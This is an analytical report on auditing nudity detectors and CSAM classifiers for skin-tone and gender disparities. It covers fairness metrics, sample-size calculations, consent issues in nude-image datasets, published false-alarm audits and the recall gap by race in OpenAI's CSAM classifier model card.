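| Equalized odds | FPR and FNR are both equal across groups |
| Calibration within groups | Among images with a score of 0.7, 70% are nude in every group, and likewise for other scores |
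| Worst-group error | The highest error rate of any group is as low as possible |

Hardt and colleagues introduced equalized odds. Write Y = 1 for a nude image and Y = 0 for a safe one, Ŷ = 1 if the detector flags it, and A for the group. Equalized odds then requires

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = b)

for any two groups a and b, and for both y = 0 and y = 1.

They also proposed a weaker condition, equal opportunity, which requires equal treatment only among people who deserve the favourable outcome, such as borrowers who would repay a loan. They label this group Y = 1, so many people read "equal opportunity" as equal recall, which for a nudity detector means equal FNR. But for someone posting a holiday picture, the favourable outcome is that the picture isn't flagged, so the condition as originally intended would be equal FPR. Because the term can be read either way, it's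 safer to name the error rate.

Unlike the other measures, worst-group error doesn't favor equal error rates for their own sake. A detector that misses 5% of nude images in one group and 10% in the other has unequal FNRs, but it is better for both groups than one that misses 20% in each, and its worst-group error is lower. With many small groups, however, error rates are noisy, so the highest measured rate is usually an overestimate, and the group that has it may be worst only by chance.

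### Why the measures conflict

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that a risk score can meet three conditions at once only in special cases. The conditions are calibration within groups, the same average score for each group's positive cases (here, nude images) and the same average score for each group's negative cases (safe images). The last two conditions compare average scores instead of error rates at a threshold.

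The argument is short. Let r be the share of a group's images that are nude, m₁ the average score of its nude images and m₀ the average score of its safe ones. If the scores are calibrated, the average score over the whole group must equal r. So

r = r·m₁ + (1 − r)·m₀, which rearranges to m₀/(1 − m₁) = r/(1 − r).

If two groups have the same m₀ and m₁, the left side is the same for both, so r must also be the same. The only exception is a perfect detector, with m₀ = 0 and m₁ = 1, for which the left side is undefined.

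Suppose nude images make up 20% of one group's images and 5% of another's, and nude images score 0.80 on average in both. Under calibration, safe images must then average 0.05 in the first group and about 0.01 in the second. Because safe images score higher on average in the group with more nudity, that group will tend to have more false alarms at a single threshold. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that meeting the conditions even approximately requires a nearly perfect detector or nearly equal shares of nudity. Equal precision conflicts with equal error rates for the same reason.

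The auditor decides how many nude and safe images go into the test set, and that choice affects any calibration or precision figure computed on it, but not the FPR or FNR. To check calibration, the auditor needs to either use a random sample of the images the detector handles in use or reweight the test set to match them.

### Choosing a measure for each use

*Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) advises choosing the measure based on which type of error causes the harm, and warns that testing only recall ignores false positives.

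When a platform removes pictures automatically, a false alarm takes down a legitimate post, so equal FPR matters most. But the same detector may also be used to catch intimate pictures posted without consent, and for the people in those pictures equal FNR matters more. A platform that uses it for both jobs needs equalized odds or something close to it. If human moderators see the scores when they review flagged pictures, calibration also matters. If a score of 0.7 meant a 70% chance of nudity for one group and 40% for another, moderators would have a reason to treat the groups differently.

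When the goal is to protect children, the false negative rate (FNR) is the first measure to check, and worst-group error is a good way to set the target. Parents need to know that the warning works for their own child, and equal failure rates across groups don't ensure that. The false positive rate (FPR) also matters if the filter blocks pictures outright.

Dataset filtering mostly requires equal FPRs, because false positives determine how much harmless material about each group is kept. The effect on a group's share can be modest. If a group supplies 10% of the safe images and the filter wrongly removes 10% of them, compared with 2% of everyone else's, its share falls to 9.3%. If FNRs are unequal, a larger share of the pornography showing one group stays in the training data, and a model trained on it may associate that group with sexual content.

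### How many images an audit needs

*KAISEN* (2026), a system for auditing clinical risk models, gives a formula for the smallest gap an audit can reliably detect. Solved for the number of images per group, it becomes

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p)/d²,

where d is the gap and p is the average of the two rates. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, meaning that an audit of a detector with no disparity will report one 5% of the time. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, so an audit will miss a real gap of size d one time in five.

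Telling a recall of 90% from one of 85% takes 686 nude images per group (p = 0.875, d = 0.05). Telling an FPR of 1% from one of 2% takes 2,317 safe images per group. The second number is larger because the gap is only one percentage point, even though an FPR of 2% means twice as many false alarms.

Halving the gap nearly quadruples the number of images needed, so separating 90% recall from 87.5% takes about 2,500 nude images per group. Lower recall also raises the requirement. In *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (2025), a nudity detector missed 21% and 25% of the nude images in two collections. At about that level of recall, detecting a 5-point gap (80% against 75%) takes about 1,100 images per group. With 308 images per group, the median subgroup size in *KAISEN*'s own benchmark, the smallest detectable gap in recall near 87.5% is about 7.5 points.

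Mistakes in the skin tone labels also make a disparity harder to detect. If one image in five is in the wrong group, recalls of 90% and 85% will look like 89% and 86%. Detecting the remaining 3-point gap takes about 1,900 nude images per group instead of 686.

The formula is for groups of equal size, but a large comparison group partly makes up for a small one. One of Leu and colleagues' datasets had 1,048 images of darker-skinned people and 8,607 of lighter-skinned people. With 1,048 images in each group, the smallest detectable gap around an FPR of 1.5% would be 1.5 percentage points. Using all 8,607 images of lighter-skinned people lowers it to 1.1 points, and adding more of these images would barely lower it further.

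An audit of three skin tone groups, with men and women analysed separately, has six cells. At the sample sizes above, the audit needs about 4,100 nude and 13,900 safe images in total.

### Pairs that differ only in skin tone

Matching can't account for every difference between two sets of photographs. An auditor can instead make two versions of each picture, one with lighter and one with darker skin, and count how often the detector's decision changes.

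Comparing lighter and darker versions of the same photographs also requires fewer pictures. Suppose a detector is tested on both versions of 500 nude photographs. It misses 40 in both versions, 10 only in the lighter version and 30 only in the darker, so the false negative rates are 10% and 14%. Because both rates come from the same photographs, the 95% interval for the gap is about 1.5 to 6.5 percentage points. With two unrelated sets of 500 and the same rates, it would be about 0 to 8 points.

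In *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018), Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues changed the skin tone in face images to test an IBM gender classifier that was right for 98.5% of light-skinned women but only 82.5% of dark-skinned women. They separated each image's luminance (its brightness) from its colour, found the most common luminance among the skin pixels and shifted it to a new value. Lightening the skin moved the score by more than 0.1 for only 13.4% of dark-skinned women, and just 5 of 212 became correct. They concluded that skin tone had a minimal effect and that something associated with it caused the disparity. This is mostly convincing, though a slower and more realistic recolouring method found a small average shift towards "female".

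Thong and colleagues got a different result with an image generator that changed the skin tone of celebrity portraits. When they lightened the skin, the accuracy of Amazon's gender classifier on men fell from 94.8% to 90.7%, while its accuracy on women barely changed. So skin tone alone can change a classifier's output, but the effect depends on the system and on who is in the picture. *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (2020) generated grids of faces that varied in skin tone and hair length, and found that such experiments can lead to different conclusions about bias than ordinary photographs do.

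The weakness is that editing leaves traces, which a detector may react to. Darkening an image can turn shadows pure black, and a badly placed edge can leave a halo around the body. If software darkens the whole picture and not only the skin, the test can't separate the effect of skin tone from that of dim light. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) reports that earlier editing methods often produced poor images or changed things they were supposed to leave alone, and its team had people check the edited pictures.

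Thong and colleagues noticed that their generator altered backgrounds and the direction of people's gaze even when it only reproduced a picture, so they compared the recoloured portraits with reproduced ones as a control, not with the originals. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026), which removes objects from pictures to see how a model's answers change, likewise passes images through the editor with an instruction to change nothing. But this control catches only the artefacts that every edit produces, and some artefacts get worse as the colour change gets bigger. To look for those, an auditor can take images of people with medium skin and make the skin lighter and darker by the same amount. If the detector misses more nude images after both changes, the editing is a likelier cause than the skin tone.

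Fully generated pictures avoid the seams but may not be a good substitute for photographs. In *UnsafeBench*, one group of classifiers had F1 scores between 0.650 and 0.833 on real sexual images and between 0.596 and 0.727 on generated ones, partly because they missed nudity in an artistic style. Generators also don't always follow the prompt, so people have to label what each picture shows, as they did for *D-Scope*.

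### Consent and the law

Most researchers who need nude images take them from the internet. Arya, Cintaqia and colleagues raised the problem in a 2024 workshop talk, *(Mis)use of nude images in machine learning research*. Their fuller 2025 review, *Stop the Nonconsensual Use of Nude Images in Research*, covers 153 computing papers that used real nude images. None discussed whether the people in the pictures had consented. More than half printed nude images as examples, some with uncensored faces, and five released the datasets they had made. Almost two thirds of the papers built a new dataset, and a fifth of those gave no source. Others drew on Reddit and 4chan, where people often post intimate pictures without consent, and one described its images as coming from "hidden or self cameras".

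The researchers argue that collecting and sharing pictures in this way is itself image-based sexual abuse, which is illegal in many countries. Even people who willingly posted nude pictures did not agree to their use in a test set. *Large image datasets* (2020) similarly objects to treating a Creative Commons licence as informed consent.

Scraped collections can also contain child abuse images. In 2025 the Canadian Centre for Child Protection examined the NudeNet dataset, which has more than 700,000 images. Its *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reports nearly 680 that it knew or suspected to be abuse images or other harmful material involving minors, including more than 120 of identified or known victims. More than 250 academic works had cited the dataset, used it or used a classifier trained on it. Comparing a dataset with lists from child protection groups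 helps, but it catches only the images that someone has already identified. LAION removed 2,236 links from its largest dataset this way, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being Cleaned of Child Sexual Abuse*.

These rules prevent auditors from fully testing a phone filter for children on their own. The filter has to recognise nude pictures of children, but ordinary researchers cannot lawfully hold a test set of them. They can measure how often it misses nude pictures of adults, but only the few bodies with legal authority to handle the images of children can test whether the same skin tone gap holds for teenagers.

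In *(Mis)use of Nude Images in Research*, McDonald, Qin and colleagues recommend that researchers working with nude images of adults acknowledge the potential for harm, leave example images out of papers, avoid redistributing the dataset, set and disclose rules for storage and deletion, and ask whether the work is necessary. They concede that researchers currently have no better source than scraping. They later proposed a data trust, which would hold nude images contributed with continuing consent and give contributors a say in how it is run.

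This arrangement suits an audit better than training, because the auditor never needs to possess the pictures. The trust could run the detector itself and hand over only the scores, the skin tone labels and the matching variables. Contributors could withdraw, and the trust could use the sample-size calculation to decide how many people to ask. Recolouring needs separate permission, since agreeing to the use of a nude photograph does not mean agreeing to let others alter it.

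## False alarms: what audits of safe images found

The main published evidence on false alarms by skin tone comes from Leu and colleagues, who found more of them for people with lighter skin. An account from inside Clarifai, a company that sells image recognition software, describes the opposite pattern. Other studies report how often detectors flag AI-generated images of people of different races, but those figures mix the detector's errors with differences in the images themselves.

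### Three detectors on everyday photographs

Leu and colleagues picked three detectors that developers already used to filter datasets or generated images, and ran them without retraining:

- a convolutional network that scores each image in five categories, which the builders of the RedCaps dataset used as a filter;
- a classifier from LAION, which takes a CLIP embedding and learned from about 242,000 images;
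- the Stable Diffusion checker, whose makers have not disclosed the 17 concepts on its list.

For the first two, an image counted as flagged if its score for "porn" or "unsafe" was above 0.7.

The photographs came from two collections that other researchers had already labelled by perceived skin tone and gender. Google Conceptual Captions (GCC) is a set of about 3 million captioned pictures that software gathered from the web. Microsoft's COCO has about 200,000 pictures, and many of them show everyday scenes. The team kept only photographs in which everyone had the same label, and treated all of them as safe. These are the false positive rates by skin tone:

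| Photographs | Detector | Lighter skin | Darker skin | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCC | Convolutional network | 0.73% | 0.10% | 0.64 |
| GCC | LAION classifier | 8.35% | 1.91% | 6.45 |
| GCC | Stable Diffusion checker | 5.19% | 1.62% | 3.57 |
| COCO | Convolutional network | 0.49% | 0.22% | 0.27 |
| COCO | LAION classifier | 2.35% | 1.18% | 1.17 |
| COCO | Stable Diffusion checker | 1.59% | 0.74% | 0.85 |

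All six comparisons show more false alarms for lighter skin. With every detector, the rate for lighter skin is about twice the rate for darker skin on COCO and at least three times as high on GCC.

The LAION classifier flagged one of the 11,685 control pictures without people, so nearly all its false alarms come from pictures of people. The Stable Diffusion checker flagged 131, or 1.1%, a higher rate than for darker-skinned people on COCO. It flagged pictures of sausages, bananas and doughnuts, which the other two detectors did not flag.

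The paper gives the wrong false positive rate for the convolutional network on the control pictures. It prints 0.397%, but the network flagged 10 of these pictures, which is 0.086%. The paper also lists 0.086 as the network's average score on them, so the correct percentage may have ended up in the wrong column. The printed rate makes it look as if the network flags darker-skinned people less often than pictures with nobody in them, but the corrected rate shows that it flags both about equally often.

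### How many photographs the rates rest on

Multiplying each rate by the number of photographs gives the number flagged. The intervals below use Newcombe's method, which handles rare events better than the usual formula.

| Photographs | Detector | Lighter skin, flagged | Darker skin, flagged | 95% interval for the gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCC | Convolutional network | 63 of 8,607 | 1 of 1,048 | 0.2 to 0.9 |
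| GCC | LAION classifier | 719 of 8,607 | 20 of 1,048 | 5.3 to 7.3 |
| GCC | Stable Diffusion checker | 447 of 8,607 | 17 of 1,048 | 2.5 to 4.4 |
| COCO | Convolutional network | 52 of 10,635 | 3 of 1,358 | −0.2 to 0.5 |
| COCO | LAION classifier | 250 of 10,635 | 16 of 1,358 | 0.4 to 1.7 |
| COCO | Stable Diffusion checker | 169 of 10,635 | 10 of 1,358 | 0.2 to 1.3 |

The convolutional network's rate of 0.10% for darker skin on GCC comes from a single flagged photograph, and two more would have tripled it. So there is very little evidence that this network flags lighter-skinned people almost eight times as often, although a gap of some size is likely.

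Five of the six intervals exclude zero. Dividing the 5% significance level by six, to allow for the number of comparisons, leaves three significant gaps: those for both CLIP-based detectors on GCC and for the LAION classifier on COCO. All six gaps point the same way, but this is weaker evidence than six independent results would be, because the three detectors scored the same photographs and two of them use the same CLIP network.

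Leu and colleagues advise caution about the skin tone result because lighter-skinned people outnumber darker-skinned people by about eight to one. This imbalance makes the rates for darker skin less precise, which the intervals already account for, but it doesn't make those rates too high or too low. A difference in what the two groups' photographs show would be a more serious problem.

### Whether gender explains the gap

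Gender had a much larger effect than skin tone on some detectors. On GCC, the LAION classifier flagged 18.5% of photographs of women and 0.66% of photographs of men. If the lighter-skinned group contained more women, it would have more false alarms even with a detector that ignored skin tone.

Suppose 40% of the lighter-skinned photographs show women, but only 10% of the darker-skinned ones do. These shares are invented, because the audit doesn't break down gender by skin tone. The expected rates are then

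0.4 × 18.5% + 0.6 × 0.66% = 7.8% for lighter skin, and

0.1 × 18.5% + 0.9 × 0.66% = 2.4% for darker skin.

That is close to the actual result of 8.4% and 1.9%. To match it exactly, women would have to make up 43% of the lighter-skinned photographs and 7% of the darker-skinned ones. Women appear in 36% of the GCC photographs with gender labels, so 43% is plausible. The 7% seems low, but the published tables don't rule it out.

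Results from the other detectors provide a stricter test of whether gender explains the skin tone gap. Gender could contribute at most the full gap between women and men, and only if one skin tone group were all women and the other all men. The next table compares that maximum with the skin tone gap.

| Photographs | Detector | Women | Men | Gender gap (points) | Skin tone gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
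| GCC | Convolutional network | 1.25% | 0.21% | 1.04 | 0.64 |
| GCC | LAION classifier | 18.53% | 0.66% | 17.87 | 6.45 |
| GCC | Stable Diffusion checker | 5.55% | 4.11% | 1.43 | 3.57 |
| COCO | Convolutional network | 0.83% | 0.24% | 0.59 | 0.27 |
| COCO | LAION classifier | 5.12% | 0.80% | 4.33 | 1.17 |
| COCO | Stable Diffusion checker | 1.25% | 1.24% | 0.01 | 0.85 |

For the Stable Diffusion checker, the skin tone gap is larger than the gender gap on both sets of photographs. A different mix of women and men therefore can't account for it. For the LAION classifier, gender could account for most or all of the gap. (The printed gender rates for GCC imply that this classifier flagged about 795 photographs, while the paper's total is 834. The discrepancy is too small to affect the argument.)

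### Other differences between the photographs

Age could matter too. On GCC, the LAION classifier flagged 12.3% of photographs of people aged 15 to 29 but only 3.5% of those aged 30 to 64, so a younger group would have more false alarms. The table's figure for children, 1.2%, is doubtful because according to the paper's conclusion, children had the highest or second-highest rate with every detector. A misplaced decimal point would explain the discrepancy, since 12.1% would put children just behind the 15-to-29 group.

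What people are doing in the picture also affects the result. Leu and colleagues made heat maps showing which parts of each image contributed most to a false alarm. For the convolutional network, these were often hands, women's faces and people eating. For the LAION classifier they were mostly faces, and in one picture the map centred on a woman's face although a man with far more bare skin stood beside her. If the web pictures of lighter-skinned people include more close-up portraits, the detectors could flag that group more often because of the framing. *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (2025) argues that other features of the photographs similarly distort gender bias scores on collections like COCO.

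Clothing can greatly change a detector's score. For The Guardian's *‘There Is No Standard’* (2023), two journalists tested detectors from Google, Microsoft and Amazon on hundreds of photographs. When one of them, Gianluca Mauro, posed bare-chested in long trousers, Microsoft's detector scored the picture below 22% for "raciness". When he put on a bra, the score rose to 97%. The test did not compare skin tones, but it shows how much a difference in clothing between two groups could distort such a comparison. Microsoft replied that its initial results did not suggest a disproportionately higher rate of false positives for women.

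Some of the false alarms in GCC may be correct detections, at least under a strict policy. The collection came from the web with little screening, and Leu and colleagues mention flagged pictures with "a more sexually explicit tone" as well as many of babies who were naked or in nappies. If such pictures are more common among the photographs of lighter-skinned people, part of the skin tone gap comes from treating every photograph as safe. Having people check the roughly 1,200 flagged pictures would settle this.

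The audit is good evidence that these three detectors, at these thresholds, flagged lighter-skinned photographs in these collections more often. It doesn't establish that lighter skin itself raises the score. The evidence for that is strongest for the Stable Diffusion checker, because gender can't explain the skin tone gap in its results.

The first finding matters to anyone filtering a dataset, whatever its cause. Darker-skinned people appear in 10.9% of the GCC photographs with skin tone labels, and filtering with the LAION classifier would raise that share to 11.5%. This would slightly reduce their under-representation, but the filter would also remove nearly a fifth of the pictures of women.

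### The Clarifai account

Around 2017, Inioluwa Deborah Raji, later known for auditing face recognition systems, worked on a nudity detector for clients of Clarifai, where she was an intern. According to MIT Technology Review's *Inioluwa Deborah Raji* (2020), the model flagged photographs of people of colour "at a much higher rate" than those of white people. Raji traced this to the training data, which used pornography as examples of unsafe images and stock photographs as examples of safe ones. The people in the pornography were more racially diverse than those in the stock photographs. She told the company, but it kept using the model.

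In an interview with Silicon Republic, Raji called the problem "a very industry-wide thing" and said she had also found racial disparities in models she trained herself. That suggests the fault wasn't limited to one product, but both articles rely on her account, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

MIT Technology Review describes the finding as a difference in flag rates, while Silicon Republic reports that the flagged photographs showed more people of colour than white people. Silicon Republic's version could be true even if the detector had equal error rates for both groups. If 70% of a client's pictures showed people of colour, about 70% of the false alarms would too. MIT Technology Review's version is the stronger claim and fits Raji's explanation better.

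Raji's report is first-hand, and she had access to the model and its training data, which outside auditors rarely get. She had also done some analysis, since she sent her code and results to Joy Buolamwini, the lead researcher on *Gender Shades*. But neither article gives an error rate, a threshold or the number of photographs, so readers can't estimate the size of the gap or check whether the pictures of each group were comparable. The account is also about race, and features other than skin tone could have caused the pattern.

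Raji's account still deserves some weight because it gives a specific, plausible reason for the disparity. It does not contradict the audit by Leu and colleagues, because detectors trained on different pictures can make opposite errors. If it is accurate, though, it rules out a general rule that nudity detectors flag images of people with darker skin less often.

### Flag rates on generated images

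Image generators are attractive for testing because they can produce thousands of pictures of people from any group. Several studies have run nudity detectors on such pictures, mostly to find out whether the generator sexualises some groups. Readers can easily mistake the results for evidence about the detector.

The share of a group's generated pictures that a detector flags depends on how many of them are really nude. If that share is π, then

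flag rate = π × recall + (1 − π) × FPR.

Flag rates alone don't show whether a gap between groups comes from the detector or the image generator. If a detector has a recall of 90% and an FPR of 5% for everyone, but the generator draws nudity in 30% of its pictures of one group and 5% of its pictures of another, the detector will flag 30.5% of the first group's pictures and 9.3% of the second's. That gap comes entirely from the generator. The detector can also cause a gap. If 10% of both groups' pictures are nude and recall is still 90%, but the FPR is 8% for one group and 2% for the other, the flag rates will be 16.2% and 10.8%.

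*Safe Latent Diffusion* (2022) used Stable Diffusion to make 100 pictures for each of a number of countries and ran NudeNet on them. NudeNet flagged more than 75% of the pictures for Japan, against a global average of 35%. The paper attributes this to the generator having learned to associate some ethnic terms with nudity. That probably explains most of the gap, because at 40 points it is six times the largest skin tone gap that Leu and colleagues found in photographs.

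*'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color* (2023) reports that Stable Diffusion pictures of Latin American women averaged 0.63 in a detector's "sexy" category, while those of women from the UK averaged 0.11. But the pictures of European and American women were mostly headshots, while those of Latin American, Mexican, Indian and Egyptian women emphasised breasts and hips. A detector that ignored skin tone could therefore produce the same gap. If the detector also overrated brown skin, the gap would be wider, but it's impossible to tell from the averages by how much.

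Stable Diffusion's own checker also blocked 17 of 150 pictures for three of the study's prompts. It replaces a blocked picture with a black one, so a user can't tell whether the alarm was false. To find out, an auditor would need to switch the checker off, keep the original pictures and run the checker on them separately.

The most recent large study of this type is *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (Doh, Gulati and colleagues, 2026). The researchers generated 26,400 pictures with two versions of Stable Diffusion, using prompts for Asian, Black and White women and men with attributes such as "happy" or "untrustworthy". An open-source detector flagged women more often than men. The paper also charts the rates by race, but its written conclusions about nudity cover only gender. Each combination of race, gender and attribute has 200 pictures per generator, so at flag rates around 10%, two of these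 groups would have to differ by about 6 percentage points before the 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero.

Doh and colleagues acknowledge that the detector may itself be biased against women. They also noticed that the generated women more often had bare necks, shoulders and cleavage, although the prompts asked only for a "front photo". This suggests that the generator accounts for at least part of the gap.

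Another weakness of generated pictures as a test of skin tone is that their labels usually come from the prompt. A prompt for a Black woman specifies a race but not a skin tone. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) cites work by Wilson, Ghosh and Caliskan in which prompts naming an ethnicity gave the least diverse skin tones of all the stigmatised identities they tested. Comparisons using generated pictures may therefore cover only a narrow range of tones within each race.

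A generated picture may not match the intended race either. *Bias at the End of the Score* examined reward models, which score generated pictures for quality and can steer a generator towards higher scores. The researchers began with pictures of people of various races and used prompts that didn't mention race. After they applied a reward model called HPS, a classifier labelled as White 89% of the pictures that had originally shown non-White people. An auditor who kept the original labels would measure false alarms for the wrong group.

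*When Image Generation Goes Wrong* (2024) found that the nude people in pictures from several Stable Diffusion models were mostly White or Asian. It looked at the racial make-up of the people shown nude, whereas *Safe Latent Diffusion* measured how often each country's pictures contained nudity. Neither figure can be used to estimate a detector's false positive rate.

### Separating the generator from the detector

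The direct solution is to have people label the generated pictures. An auditor can then use the pictures labelled safe to calculate the detector's false positive rate for each group, and the share labelled nude shows how often the generator draws nudity. For *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (2025), participants rated generated pictures for skin tone and for how unsafe they were. An auditor could run a detector on the same pictures and compare its decisions with the ratings. But participants placed 86.5% of the pictures in Fitzpatrick types I to III, so the auditor would have to generate more pictures of people with darker skin.

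Measuring bare skin separately is an easier way to check a detector's results. *Bias at the End of the Score* steered generators with the reward model PickScore and found that the share of pictures flagged by the Freepik detector rose by 19 points for women and 7 points for men. The detector might have been more sensitive to women, so the study also measured exposed skin, which increased 2.3 times as much for women as for men. This supports the view that the pictures themselves had changed. The study did not report flag rates by race, although its prompts covered six racial and ethnic groups. It also tried to classify skin tone, but the estimates were too sensitive to lighting and shading.

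Overall block rates are less useful. *CuRe* (2025), a study of how well generators depict different cultures, reports the share of pictures left after each system's safety filters refused some. In the "People" category, Stable Diffusion 1.5 returned 98.8% and DALL-E 3 returned 33.5%. The figures aren't broken down by race or skin tone, and they don't show how many refusals were mistakes. But strictness clearly varies between systems, and a filter that blocks very little cannot have a large gap in false alarms.

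### Newer detectors

The detectors that Leu and colleagues tested are several years old, and some operators have moved to vision-language models. *Architecture Matters* (Zawadzka and Głomb, 2026) compared such models with older classifiers on the same labelled GCC photographs. Two models were stricter with pictures of men, and two removed more pictures of women. The models also gave written reasons for their decisions, but those that reasoned were not consistently less biased.

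These results cover only gender, but they are a reason not to assume that the 2024 skin tone result applies to current detectors. The gender gap, which was much larger than the skin tone gap for the LAION classifier, can change direction from one model to the next, so the skin tone gap may too.

The GCC labels include skin tone, so Zawadzka and Głomb's comparison could be extended without collecting new photographs. The most useful version would report results separately for lighter-skinned women, darker-skinned women, lighter-skinned men and darker-skinned men, which would remove the uncertainty about gender in the earlier audit. The number of darker-skinned women would limit how small a gap it could detect. If women appear in a third of the 1,048 photographs of darker-skinned people, the sample would have about 350 photographs of darker-skinned women. At a false positive rate near 18%,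 that is enough to detect a gap of about 6 percentage points between lighter- and darker-skinned women, but not one of 2 or 3.

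## Missed images: what is known about detection rates by group

Researchers know much less about missed images than about false alarms. Leu and colleagues, for instance, had no suitable nude images and measured only false alarms. The most informative recent figures come from a related tool, OpenAI's classifier for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). It missed 38.7% of the positive test images tagged as Black, compared with 9.7% to 15.5% of those in the other reported racial groups.

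### Why vendors seldom publish recall by group

Precision is fairly easy to measure on a working platform, because moderators look at the flagged images anyway. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that reviewers at fal, an early user of OpenAI's classifier, confirmed 72% of its high-confidence flags. Recall is harder to measure, because the images the detector missed are mixed in with everything else it did not flag.

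Suppose again that 20 of 1,000 images are nude and a detector catches 18 of them while wrongly flagging 49 safe ones. The two nude images it misses are among the 933 unflagged images. At that rate, a reviewer would have to look through about 47,000 unflagged images to find 100 misses. If a group supplies a tenth of the images and nobody has sorted them by group beforehand, finding 100 misses from that group would mean looking through about 470,000.

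A labelled test set avoids this search, but few auditors can properly hold one. The main obstacle for images of adults is getting consent. The law restricts who can hold such images of children, so outsiders can't independently check a vendor's recall on them.

Vendors also have little commercial reason to publish. François, Mitchell and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI ‘Model Cards’ Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*, count fewer than five commercial classifiers for previously unseen CSAM. Two of them, Thorn's Safer and Google's Content Safety API, make up the overwhelming majority of the third-party classifiers that platforms say they use. Because customers can't easily switch, they can't press for better documentation. The first company to publish imperfect results would also have no competitor's figures to compare them with.

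Some people object that publishing a detector's weaknesses helps abusers get around it. François and colleagues reply that abusers find weaknesses anyway, and that a safety team that doesn't know about them can't send the affected images to human reviewers.

When companies do publish recall, they may give only an overall figure. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a test of the image generator's filters. The company generated 3,112 images from prompts designed to break its rules, and an automated grader judged that 685 of the images did. The filter that inspects images caught 598 of the 685, or 87.3%. Adding the filter that inspects prompts raised the total to 96.1%. These figures cover every kind of forbidden image, including violence, and the card doesn't break them down by race or skin tone.

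A breakdown from this kind of test could still mislead, because an image counts as a violation only if the grader labels it as one. Suppose the filter catches 70 of 100 nude images of dark-skinned people. If the grader labels only 80 of the 100 as nude, including all 70 that the filter caught, the measured recall will be 70 out of 80, or 87.5%, although the true recall is 70%. People would have to label the images to avoid this error.

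### The figures in OpenAI's model card

OpenAI (2026) published a model card for its CSAM classifier on 16 November 2026. ROOST, which makes free software for online safety teams, calls the card the first for any classifier of this kind (*More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency*, 2026). The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which runs the American reporting system for such images, gave OpenAI controlled access to data from past cases for training and testing.

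The card breaks down results by estimated age, race and sex. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, give the recall of the classifier's main signal by race:

| Positive images | Recall | Missed per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Tagged as Black | 61.3% | 387 |
| Other reported group with the lowest recall | 84.5% | 155 |
| Other reported group with the highest recall | 90.3% | 97 |

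For every 1,000 positive images, the classifier misses 232 to 290 more when the images are tagged as Black, or two and a half to four times as many.

An overall recall figure would have hidden most of this gap. If images tagged as Black made up 10% of the positives and recall for the rest averaged 87%, overall recall would be 84.4%, less than three points below recall for the rest. OpenAI's comparison with its existing tool could also hide differences between groups. The company estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images while finding about as many abusive ones, according to Newsroom America. The number of abusive images found could stay the same even if recall fell for one group and rose for another.

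According to ROOST, the card also acknowledges that the classifier performs worse on images of the youngest children and that OpenAI has not tested it on video. The card states that precision on a test set can be very different from precision on real traffic. Recall can shift too, since it depends on which positive images are in the test.

### How much the gap could change

This table applies the usual formula to the smallest of the gaps, 23.2 percentage points, for three possible group sizes:

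| Positive images in each group | 95% interval for the gap (points) |
|---|---|
| 50 | 6 to 40 |
| 200 | 15 to 32 |
| 1,000 | 19 to 27 |

A gap this large is hard to attribute to chance, even in a fairly small test. The first row is approximate, because at 84.5% recall a group of 50 would have about eight misses.

The intervals are calculated as if the images were unrelated, but images from past cases may be related. If several come from one case, the classifier will tend to get them all right or all wrong. A standard correction divides the number of images by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of images per case and ρ is the correlation between results within a case. With 200 images per group, ten per case and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 5.5. The test is then only as precise as one with about 36 unrelated images per group, and the interval widens to about 3.5 to 43 points. Removing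 duplicates doesn't solve the problem, since different pictures from one case can still look alike.

The groups may also contain different kinds of images. The children's ages may differ, for example, and results are weaker for the youngest. Suppose recall is 50% for the youngest children and 90% for everyone else, regardless of race. Age could then explain the whole gap only if the youngest children made up 72% of the images tagged as Black and 14% of those in the group with 84.5% recall. A difference that extreme seems unlikely, but a smaller one could account for part of the gap. Differences in image quality or the share of AI-generated images could also contribute.

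Rodriguez and colleagues reasonably conclude that, if their test set is "true to life", abuse of Black children could be more likely to go undetected. A safety team using the classifier has good reason to plan for the gap now, because wrongly assuming equal recall would harm the children whose images the classifier misses.

### What carries over to nudity detectors

Nudity detection and CSAM classification overlap, but a CSAM classifier has to leave out nude pictures of adults, which a nudity detector should flag, and catch some images that contain no explicit nudity. OpenAI's *CSAM guidance* tells developers that its general moderation model is no substitute for dedicated CSAM detection, and that the model's category for sexual content involving minors works only on text.

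Because the task also depends on age, the gap could arise even if the classifier recognises nudity equally well in every group. For example, it might first recognise sexual content and then recognise that the person is a child. If the first step succeeded 95% of the time for every group, the second would have to succeed 64.5% of the time for images tagged as Black and 89% to 95% of the time for the others to produce the reported figures. A real network needn't work in separate steps, and the fault could equally lie in the first step. The published recall is consistent with any of these possibilities, so 61.3% can't be used as an estimate of how often nudity detectors recognise nude pictures of Black people.

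The connection is closer in systems that actually have two steps. François and colleagues describe a method that combines a nudity detector with a model that estimates age, which lets developers avoid training on abuse images. If the nudity detector misses an image, the whole system misses it. If both models have a recall of 90% for one group and 80% for another, and their errors are independent, the combined recall is 81% for the first group and 64% for the second, so the gap grows from 10 points in each model to 17 points in the combined system.

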